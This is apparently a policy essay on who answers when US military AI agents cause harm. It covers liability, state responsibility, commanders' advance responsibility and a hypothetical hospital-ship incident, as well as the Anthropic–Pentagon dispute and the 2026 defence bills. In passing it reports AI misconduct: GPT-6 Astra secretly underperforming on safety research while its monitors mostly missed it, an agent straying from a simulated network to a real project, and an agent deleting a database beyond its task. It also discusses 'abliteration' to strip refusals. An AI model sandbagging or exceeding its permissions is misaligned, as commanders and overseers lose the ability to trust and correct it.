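AI agents make that gap difficult to define. Suppose the Army tells an agent to install a patch and it deletes a database. The agent departed from its instructions, but it is unclear whether the supplier did. A plaintiff could argue that the supplier trained the model and sold it as fit for the job. The supplier could reply that the Army ran the agent, wrote its instructions and gave it permission to delete databases. *Hencely* doesn't settle this. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the supplier was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm.

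The model's developer is often a different company from the supplier of the finished system. To hold the developer liable, a plaintiff would also have to show that the flaw was in the model, not in the tools or instructions that others added.

### The state

Between countries, it matters much less who or what made the decision. Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state answers for what its own organs do, including its armed forces. Article 7 extends this to acts that exceed an organ's authority or go against its orders. If a Navy agent shuts down a foreign port, the port's government has to show that the act came from the US Navy and broke an international obligation, but it needn't prove that any officer intended it. The United States would then owe reparation, such as payment or an apology.

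Proving where a cyber operation came from can be hard. Malik and colleagues cite the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of cyber law, which warns that tracing an operation to government computers is usually not enough proof.

The case is harder if a private company ran the agent, because the other country might then have to show that the United States instructed the company or effectively controlled the operation. In a 1986 case about American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that financing and equipping a group, and even choosing its targets, did not by themselves amount to the control needed to make a state responsible for everything the group did.

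### The responsibility gap

Holding a state responsible doesn't settle whether any person is to blame. Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is to blame for what some machines do, because people are responsible only for what they can control. In his account, a manufacturer passes control to the user by describing what the machine will do. For example, the user is responsible if a house burns down during normal use of a candle, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

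Matthias then imagines a lift that keeps learning from a building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the lift had changed its own program since the sale. The building's owner couldn't have predicted it either, so nobody had enough control to be responsible.

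Unlike the lift, most AI agents run on models that stay fixed between updates. The problem remains, however, because no developer can supply a manual that lists what an agent will do with every instruction and document.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applies a similar argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. The programmers couldn't predict or control its choice, and they may have warned the military of the risk. The commander ordered the mission but not the bombing. Punishing the machine is pointless if it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and that using such a weapon would therefore be wrong.

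Sparrow adds that human approval doesn't fully solve this, because a pilot who fires based on an AI's analysis depends on decisions the pilot didn't make. The strike on the school in Minab raised the same problem.

Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that Sparrow's argument applies only to a machine that chooses its own ends but can't suffer, and that no military robot of the time fitted that description. Sparrow accepts that the commander is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, as with an artillery shell that lands off target.

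Today's agents are closer to artillery, since they choose the means to an aim that someone gave them. But they can stray further than a shell, which usually lands near its target even when it misses. Mythos 5, for example, strayed from a simulated network to a real software project.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that somebody chose to use the machine. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* would base responsibility on that choice. Commanders would answer for selecting a certified system and for setting where and for how long it may act, rather than for each attack.

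Champagne and Tonkens go further and propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a senior person publicly agrees, before the machine goes into use, to take the blame or praise for whatever it does. They compare this to a ship's captain, who answers for the crew's mistakes as part of the job. If nobody will accept this responsibility, the military shouldn't use the machine.

Australia's defence policy requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each AI-enabled function and doesn't allow accountability to pass to a technology, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Officers must document every handover of accountability.

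Champagne and Tonkens argue that it is fair to hold a commander responsible for an agent's unforeseeable actions if the commander consents freely and knows the risks. Military life makes both conditions doubtful. A unit is not allowed to refuse a system whose risk a senior Pentagon committee has accepted for the whole department, so its commander has no real choice. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that a commander may also do wrong by rejecting AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm. And the commander may not know the risks, because a supplier can replace the model after the commander has signed.

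Speed is another problem. Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, describes agents that finish acting before anyone can intervene. The commander then "owns the consequence but never owned the decision". Oktenli wants a mechanism outside the model to hold high-stakes actions briefly so that the commander can decide whether to authorise them, and to cancel them if no authorisation arrives.

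"Foreseeable" can also refer to either the number of mistakes or a particular mistake. Suppose an agent will isolate 5,000 computers a year, and tests can't rule out an error rate of 0.1%. The commander can foresee up to about five wrong isolations a year, but not which computers they will affect. It is fair to expect the commander to ask which computers would be worst to isolate by mistake and put them off limits, but not to treat him or her as having known about a particular mistake.

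What is fair also depends on what being answerable involves. A commander can reasonably agree in advance to explain any incident and correct its cause. Losing the post without personal fault is harsher, but officers already accept that risk. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship while the destroyer's captain was asleep in his cabin, and seven sailors died. The Navy removed him from command and brought criminal charges, which it dropped in 2019. A commander should be imprisoned only on proof of what he or she knew or neglected, and signing an agreement in advance doesn't prove knowledge or neglect. Champagne and Tonkens therefore go too far in counting imprisonment among the possible punishments.

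### Commanding agents as subordinates

Major Cody Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer, argued in War on the Rocks in August 2026 that the military should command agents as subordinates instead of using them as tools. People are answerable for how they use the authority they receive, but agents are not. He concluded that "commanders must own every authority and risk", so that nobody can use their agents' actions as an excuse.

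Nichols proposes giving about six officers an agent unit each for a year. Each unit would have ten people, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the technology, and agents would do the rest of the work. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. They would record model versions, orders, the tasks that agents set and every human intervention.

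This makes advance responsibility fairer, because the commander would control the model and have staff who understand it. There is little evidence that the arrangement works. Nichols has led dozens of agents since 2023, but only as a hobby, using them to find underpriced computer hardware. He acknowledges that their failures cost only his own money and that nobody audits him.

Agents also lack much of what makes subordinates answerable. Investigators can question a sergeant under oath and compare the answers with those of other witnesses. An agent can explain its actions too, but Dykstra warns that the explanation may be incomplete or may not reflect what caused them. Nichols agrees that an agent has "no career to end", so it lacks a sergeant's fear of punishment.

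The most serious difference is that people can refuse. American service members must disobey clearly unlawful orders. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American soldiers and fleeing villagers and helped save some of them. Nichols would use "abliteration", a technique that alters a model to remove its built-in refusals. He argues that suppliers add these refusals to limit their liability or to comply with foreign governments' rules. Instead, he would have engineers train the model on the law of war and officials test it before a unit receives it.

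A military model that refuses to discuss weapons is of little use, so Nichols has a point. But he acknowledges that abliteration is imprecise, and it might also remove refusals that protect civilians. If ten people and their agents replace a unit of 100, up to 90 fewer people can object to an unlawful order. An agent should therefore be able to stop work and openly report such an order to the unit's lawyer as well as its commander. Silent refusal would be worse than obeying or objecting, as GPT-6 Astra's hidden underperformance on safety research suggests.

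Calling an agent a subordinate also doesn't legally make it one. Nichols's principle would need a regulation that specifies what the commander must explain, correct or lose when an agent fails.

### A hospital ship cut off from shore

Suppose a Navy AI agent is allowed to disconnect any ship whose network seems to be under attack. One night a hospital ship sends large scans to specialists ashore. The agent mistakes this for data theft and cuts the ship's connection, passing every permission check. For 40 minutes the doctors can't open records stored ashore, and two patients die after receiving drugs that their records would have ruled out. One is an American sailor and the other a local fisherman.

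The valid permissions show only that the system allowed the action. Who answers for it depends on what else investigators find:

| Finding | Who mainly answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The commander required human approval for medical ships, but an administrator left this one off the list | The administrator, and perhaps a supervisor | Neglect of a known duty |
| The commander let the agent isolate any ship, despite a test report about this exact mistake | The commander | A specific warning |
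| The Navy approved the agent without a required test on medical networks | The authorising official | A skipped assessment |
| A duty officer approved the isolation, and the screen said "hospital ship, surgery under way" | The duty officer | Enough information to refuse |
| The duty officer approved it, but the screen said only "vessel 12" | Whoever designed the approval step | The officer had nothing to judge by |
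| The supplier had replaced the model without the notice its contract required, and the old model handles the same data correctly | The supplier | A departure from the government's terms |
| The rules were sensible, everyone followed them, and no test had pointed to the problem | The state pays, and a named officer explains and corrects | Nobody deserves punishment |
| The logs are missing | Whoever had to keep them, at least for the loss | Nobody can prove the rest |

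More than one party can be at fault for what an agent does. A commander who set the limits too wide is still at fault even if the supplier also changed the model.

The fisherman's family could seek compensation under the Foreign Claims Act. The Act covers harm from American forces' non-combat activities abroad, so the Navy might oppose the claim by arguing that defending a network in wartime counts as combat. The sailor's family could probably sue only the supplier, and would need the logs to show that the supplier departed from the Navy's instructions.

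If the ship belonged to another country, that country could also make a claim against the United States. The Second Geneva Convention requires the parties to a war to respect and protect hospital ships. Under Article 4, it wouldn't matter which person in the table was at fault.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to state in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risks. For this agent, the Navy could name the officer who decides which ships are off limits and the one who must act on test reports, so that investigators would know whom to question first.

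### Outside scrutiny and secrecy

In the American system, commanders decide whether to prosecute most military offences, including neglect of duty. The officer who decides whether to charge the administrator might be the one who set the agent's limits, so scrutiny from outside the chain of command matters.

The Department of Defense has an inspector general who can demand documents and question staff. But the defence secretary can block an inquiry that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if blocking it is necessary to protect national security. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days of the secretary doing so. The inspector general also depends on the President to stay in the job, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the one then serving, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

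Legislative committees can see secret material, but often not material about a current operation. Malik and colleagues compared committees in six countries and found that, at most, only the US intelligence committees could lawfully receive a report on a particular cyber operation as it began. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee may examine an operation only if it and the Prime Minister agree that the operation is over. Australian law bars its committee from reviewing particular operations, even past ones. In Canada, which was not one of the six, a minister can block the review of a current operation but must give reasons, and the block ends with the operation.

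The Pentagon must notify Congress within 48 hours of certain missions to kill or capture people. It briefs Congress on cyber operations once a quarter, but another law requires notice within 48 hours of some high-risk cyber operations, mainly against countries with which the United States is not openly at war. Malik and colleagues overstate the difference by contrasting the 48-hour deadline for kill-or-capture missions with only the quarterly cyber briefings. Neither cyber rule appears to require the Pentagon to report how much an AI agent decided.

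Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber attack that could affect civilians. The committee could then privately question the technical staff who reviewed the system, because false testimony is harder to sustain than a misleading summary. The proposal excludes defensive tools, so it wouldn't cover the hospital ship's agent.

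Courts can force both sides to produce evidence. The three dissenting judges in *Hencely* warned that such cases could expose classified material and lead to lawyers cross-examining commanders about wartime decisions, according to the law firm Freshfields.

The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised this privilege in 1953, after a bomber testing secret equipment crashed and killed three civilian engineers. Their widows wanted the accident report, but the court let the Air Force withhold it without any judge reading it. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures but gave no details of the secret equipment. In a suit over an AI agent, a judge should at least read the disputed logs in private before accepting that they must stay secret.

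## Who sets the limits: governments, legislatures and suppliers

Investigators can judge whether an agent exceeded its limits only if somebody set those limits beforehand. Suppose a country wants no AI agent on its defence networks to compile files on its citizens. The defence ministry can make that a policy, the legislature can make it a law, and the company that supplies the model can write it into the contract or train the model to refuse. In the United States, all three tried to set limits on military AI in 2026, and they disagreed about who should have final authority.

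### Policy, statute and contract

Each place has different weaknesses:

| Where the limit is written | Who can change it | Who can see it | What happens if someone ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government policy | The official who issued it, or a superior, sometimes in a day | The public, unless it is classified | Discipline, if superiors want it |
| Statute | The legislature, usually over months | The public | Hearings, lost funding and sometimes a lawsuit |
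| Supplier's contract | The government and the supplier together | Usually only those two | The supplier can sue or withdraw, if it finds out |
| The model's training | The supplier, with any update | Nobody directly, though testers can look for refusals | The model may refuse, but not reliably |

In a 2021 memo on responsible AI, the Pentagon called for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring of AI projects. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's October review of such projects, said that the memo is "not a department instruction", KJZZ reported. The Pentagon did not repeal the policy, but it did not assign enough people to carry it out. Its office that teaches staff about the memo had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in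 April, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

A statute is harder to drop, but a government can still fail to comply with it. For example, the government missed its legal deadline for publishing the surveillance court's ruling on filtering tools.

### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy intended to make the department "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". It takes the view that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI. Three of its orders affect the limits on agents:

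- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", and officials had 180 days to add this wording.
- The newest models should reach users within 30 days of their public release.
- A new board can waive requirements that slow AI down, unless a statute imposes them.

Whether a limit is set in policy or in law matters much more when the board can waive requirements. The board could waive a security test that exists only in a Pentagon manual, but not one that Congress has required.

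The 30-day target leaves little time for testing. A month of daily checks is probably enough for an agent that drafts memos, but not for one that can isolate servers, because servers rarely need isolating.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national security work. It replaced a memorandum the Biden administration issued in October 2024, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

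The Biden memorandum came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI and required testing and human oversight for others. For example, agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. The White House withdrew the memorandum "and associated guidance", which seems to include that framework. It ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September, but no public version appears to have come out by early December. Unless officials issued the new policy in secret, agencies have had no common list of prohibited uses since June.

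The new memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". This would solve a problem for anyone who tests agents, because a supplier could no longer replace a model without telling the official who had accepted its risk. It could also delay urgent repairs. If a supplier discovered that a certain kind of hidden instruction could hijack its agents, it would need approval before fixing them.

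The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as possible to monitor and, when necessary, to correct. This definition doesn't require a person to approve anything, so an agent that acts first and reports afterwards could qualify. The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", so an agent apparently can't be part of it, even if officers start to treat agents as subordinates.

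Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, but they can grant waivers for up to a year. *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*, a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's text doesn't go quite that far, because a company that states its limits before signing, and can't switch anything off afterwards, isn't clearly acting against any of the policies. But officials will decide what counts as acting against them, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue if officials ignore it or interpret it too broadly.

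The memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. The criticism has some force, because a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law.

Little of what the memorandum ordered is publicly visible. The Pentagon missed its deadline for publishing a new Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. A classified annex was also due by 3 September, but outsiders can't tell whether it exists. Standard methods for testing AI systems were due a month later, but only for internal review. New Pentagon software rules took effect in September, but it isn't clear that the memorandum prompted them.

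### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The memorandum's rules on suppliers followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations, it asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

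The Pentagon could promise to obey the law and still reject both exceptions, because the law permits some of what Anthropic wanted to rule out. American agencies can buy people's location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI agent could combine those records into files on millions of people. No American law bans autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 allows them after a review.

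Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a term that officials normally use for foreign threats, as MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* notes. The war on Iran began the next day, when Claude was still part of the Maven targeting system.

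In March the government made the label official under two laws, a defence procurement statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic challenged the first designation in a federal court in San Francisco and the second in the appeals court in Washington, and the courts reached opposite results.

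In August the San Francisco court ruled that the first designation was invalid under the statute and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. Judge Rita Lin wrote that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the second designation by two to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed. It had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but said the law concerned what Anthropic does, "not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that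 the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

The majority's reasoning could apply to many other companies. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government's version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the judges found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems. Every supplier trains its models and can usually update them, and most models refuse some tasks. Anthropic differed mainly in stating openly which uses it would not support. A supplier that reads the ruling this way may decide not to state its objections, which would make its models harder for the military to assess.

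The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department. It doesn't ban those products from the rest of the federal government. As of September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Claude by October.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported a rehearing.

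The government opposed the request on 18 November and said the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December. The San Francisco ruling protects Anthropic from one designation, but the other designation still keeps Claude out of Pentagon work.

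### The agreements with other suppliers

Within hours of Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI agreed to provide the Pentagon with models for classified networks. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to run AI on those networks for lawful operational use. The full contracts are not public, but OpenAI has published part of its terms, and journalists have reported some of Google's.

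OpenAI's terms allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen this limit without changing the contract, by revising its own Directive 3000.09 to require less human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, which brought the terms closer to what Anthropic had asked for. OpenAI also said it would keep control of its safety software.

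Google's reported terms let the Pentagon use the company's AI system for any lawful government purpose. They state that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but they give Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. If the Pentagon and Google disagreed about what oversight is "appropriate", the Pentagon would decide. Google could object, and perhaps decline to renew the contract.

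All three companies state objections to similar uses, but they differ on who should settle a disputed case. Anthropic wanted its two exceptions to hold even when the Pentagon considered a use lawful. Neither of the other companies' agreements clearly provides for that.

### The case for leaving the decision to elected governments

Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not a company's directors. On this view, no manager at a software firm should be able to stop a lawful strike that the responsible commander has approved. Missile makers don't choose targets either. The memorandum similarly links public trust in the military to an "unbroken chain of command and accountability".

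Private limits can also be unpredictable. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his company's Starlink satellite internet to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. Someone who held no public office decided whether a military operation could go ahead. With AI agents, eight suppliers could have eight sets of rules, and any set could change after a merger. An agent might accept an officer's task on one network and refuse it on another.

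Replacing a supplier takes time too. The Pentagon needed more than half a year to move its classified work off Claude. A supplier that withdrew its model during a war could leave units without a tool they relied on.

### The case for letting suppliers refuse

A supplier usually knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. Aircraft makers publish the speeds and loads beyond which an aircraft may break up, and nobody regards this as a veto over air operations. Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons similarly concerned what the model could do reliably, as well as what the military ought to do.

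"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a court may not correct them for years. The law can lag behind the technology too. Buying location records threatened few people's privacy when analysts had to read the records one by one, but an agent can go through millions.

A company is not normally obliged to sell to the military. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. This took Google's engineers off the project but did not limit what the military did. The Pentagon continued with other companies, and Maven later grew into the system that recommended targets in Iran.

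### What follows for agents on defence networks

The government has the better argument about agents already in use. A commander who relies on an agent to route fuel needs to know that the supplier can't switch it off over a disagreement. The Pentagon can prevent that without silencing suppliers by running the model on its own servers and approving each update.

Suppliers have the better argument before a contract is signed. If a company openly says it won't support a use, the government can buy from another company, and it had at least eight others to choose from. Barring every contractor from using the company's products in Pentagon work goes well beyond declining to buy them.

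Limits trained into a model deserve more suspicion than limits written into a contract, because an officer can read the contract before giving an agent a job but can't check the model's training in the same way. When GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without saying so, OpenAI's own monitors mostly missed it. A supplier that wants its model to refuse certain military tasks should therefore list those tasks for the buyer and have the model refuse them openly.

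However, supplier limits are no substitute for law, because they protect the public only until a competitor agrees to do the work. In Anthropic's case, a competitor agreed within hours.

### The House and Senate defence bills

Congress usually passes an annual defence authorisation bill that sets military policy and spending limits. The House and Senate versions for fiscal 2027 both contain rules on AI.

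The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but requires systems to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
- include ways to intervene or terminate an operation
- have fail-safes that let a person take manual control
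- give controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic they used to select targets
- comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

Much of this resembles good practice for any AI agent. The target records would have been especially useful after the strike on the school in Minab, because investigators could have seen which database entry led to the recommendation and how old that entry was.

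The committee would also write the existing senior review of autonomous weapons into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting Directive 3000.09. An independent Pentagon testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it might have to test more systems with far fewer people.

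A further provision bars AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It doesn't bar AI from nuclear targeting, as a separate bill proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. An AI agent could still draw up the list of targets from which a president chooses, or assess whether a warning of an incoming attack is real. Those tasks can shape the decision even if a person makes it.

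The Senate text also creates a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because they are more common than disasters. If a duty officer at one base stops an agent from deleting a database, other bases with the same agent can fix its permissions before it deletes one of theirs.

The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, as Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*. The bill would create a system for reporting AI incidents and speed up the approval of new models. These provisions could work well together if the officials who approve models also read the incident reports. Otherwise, faster approval would spread a flawed model to more units before anyone noticed a pattern in the incidents.

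The Senate text specifies what a system must do in much more detail, while the House bill focuses more on getting models into use. Both include incident reporting, so it probably has the best chance of surviving negotiations. The Senate rules also have bipartisan support, because the committee's Republican majority accepted text that came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

### The bills after the November elections

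By early December neither set of rules was law. Negotiators were still combining the two versions when Congress returned after elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identifies total defence spending as the hardest dispute, followed by how Congress should respond to renewed military action against Iran, so the AI rules could fail because of disputes unrelated to AI. In early December, the bill's support for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command also looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

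If Congress doesn't pass a bill before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, both versions lapse and the committees have to start again. The Senate's AI rules might then return stricter, since Democrats wrote most of them and will lead the committees. Some other Democratic proposals had more specific protections against domestic surveillance. President Trump could still veto the new bill.

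### Which rules reach network agents

Most of the detailed rules concern weapons, while most of the Pentagon's agents work on files, messages and servers:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach an agent that only works on a network? |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" wording in AI contracts | In force as policy | Yes, but it removes limits |
| No changes by suppliers without approval | In force as policy | Yes, if forces depend on the agent |
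| General policy on AI in national security systems | Due in September, not public | Yes |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | In force as policy, and in the Senate text | No |
| Human supervision and means of termination | Senate text | Probably only if it takes part in the use of force |
| Records of target selection | Senate text | Possibly, if it recommends targets |
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Senate text | Yes, for that decision |
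| Incident repository or reporting | Both bills | Probably, depending on the final definitions |
| Faster approval of models | House bill | Yes |

The rules that clearly apply to network agents mostly concern how the Pentagon buys and approves models. The rules on supervising a system, stopping it and recording its choices are written mainly for weapons. Those rules might therefore not cover an agent that wrongly cuts a hospital ship's network connection to shore, though the overdue general policy could.

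Congress could narrow this gap by extending the Senate's requirements for supervision, termination and records to network agents. Applying them to every agent on GenAI.mil would create excessive paperwork for tools that only summarise meetings. A better test would be whether an agent can change a military system without a person's approval. That would cover agents that isolate servers or reroute fuel, but not those that only draft text.
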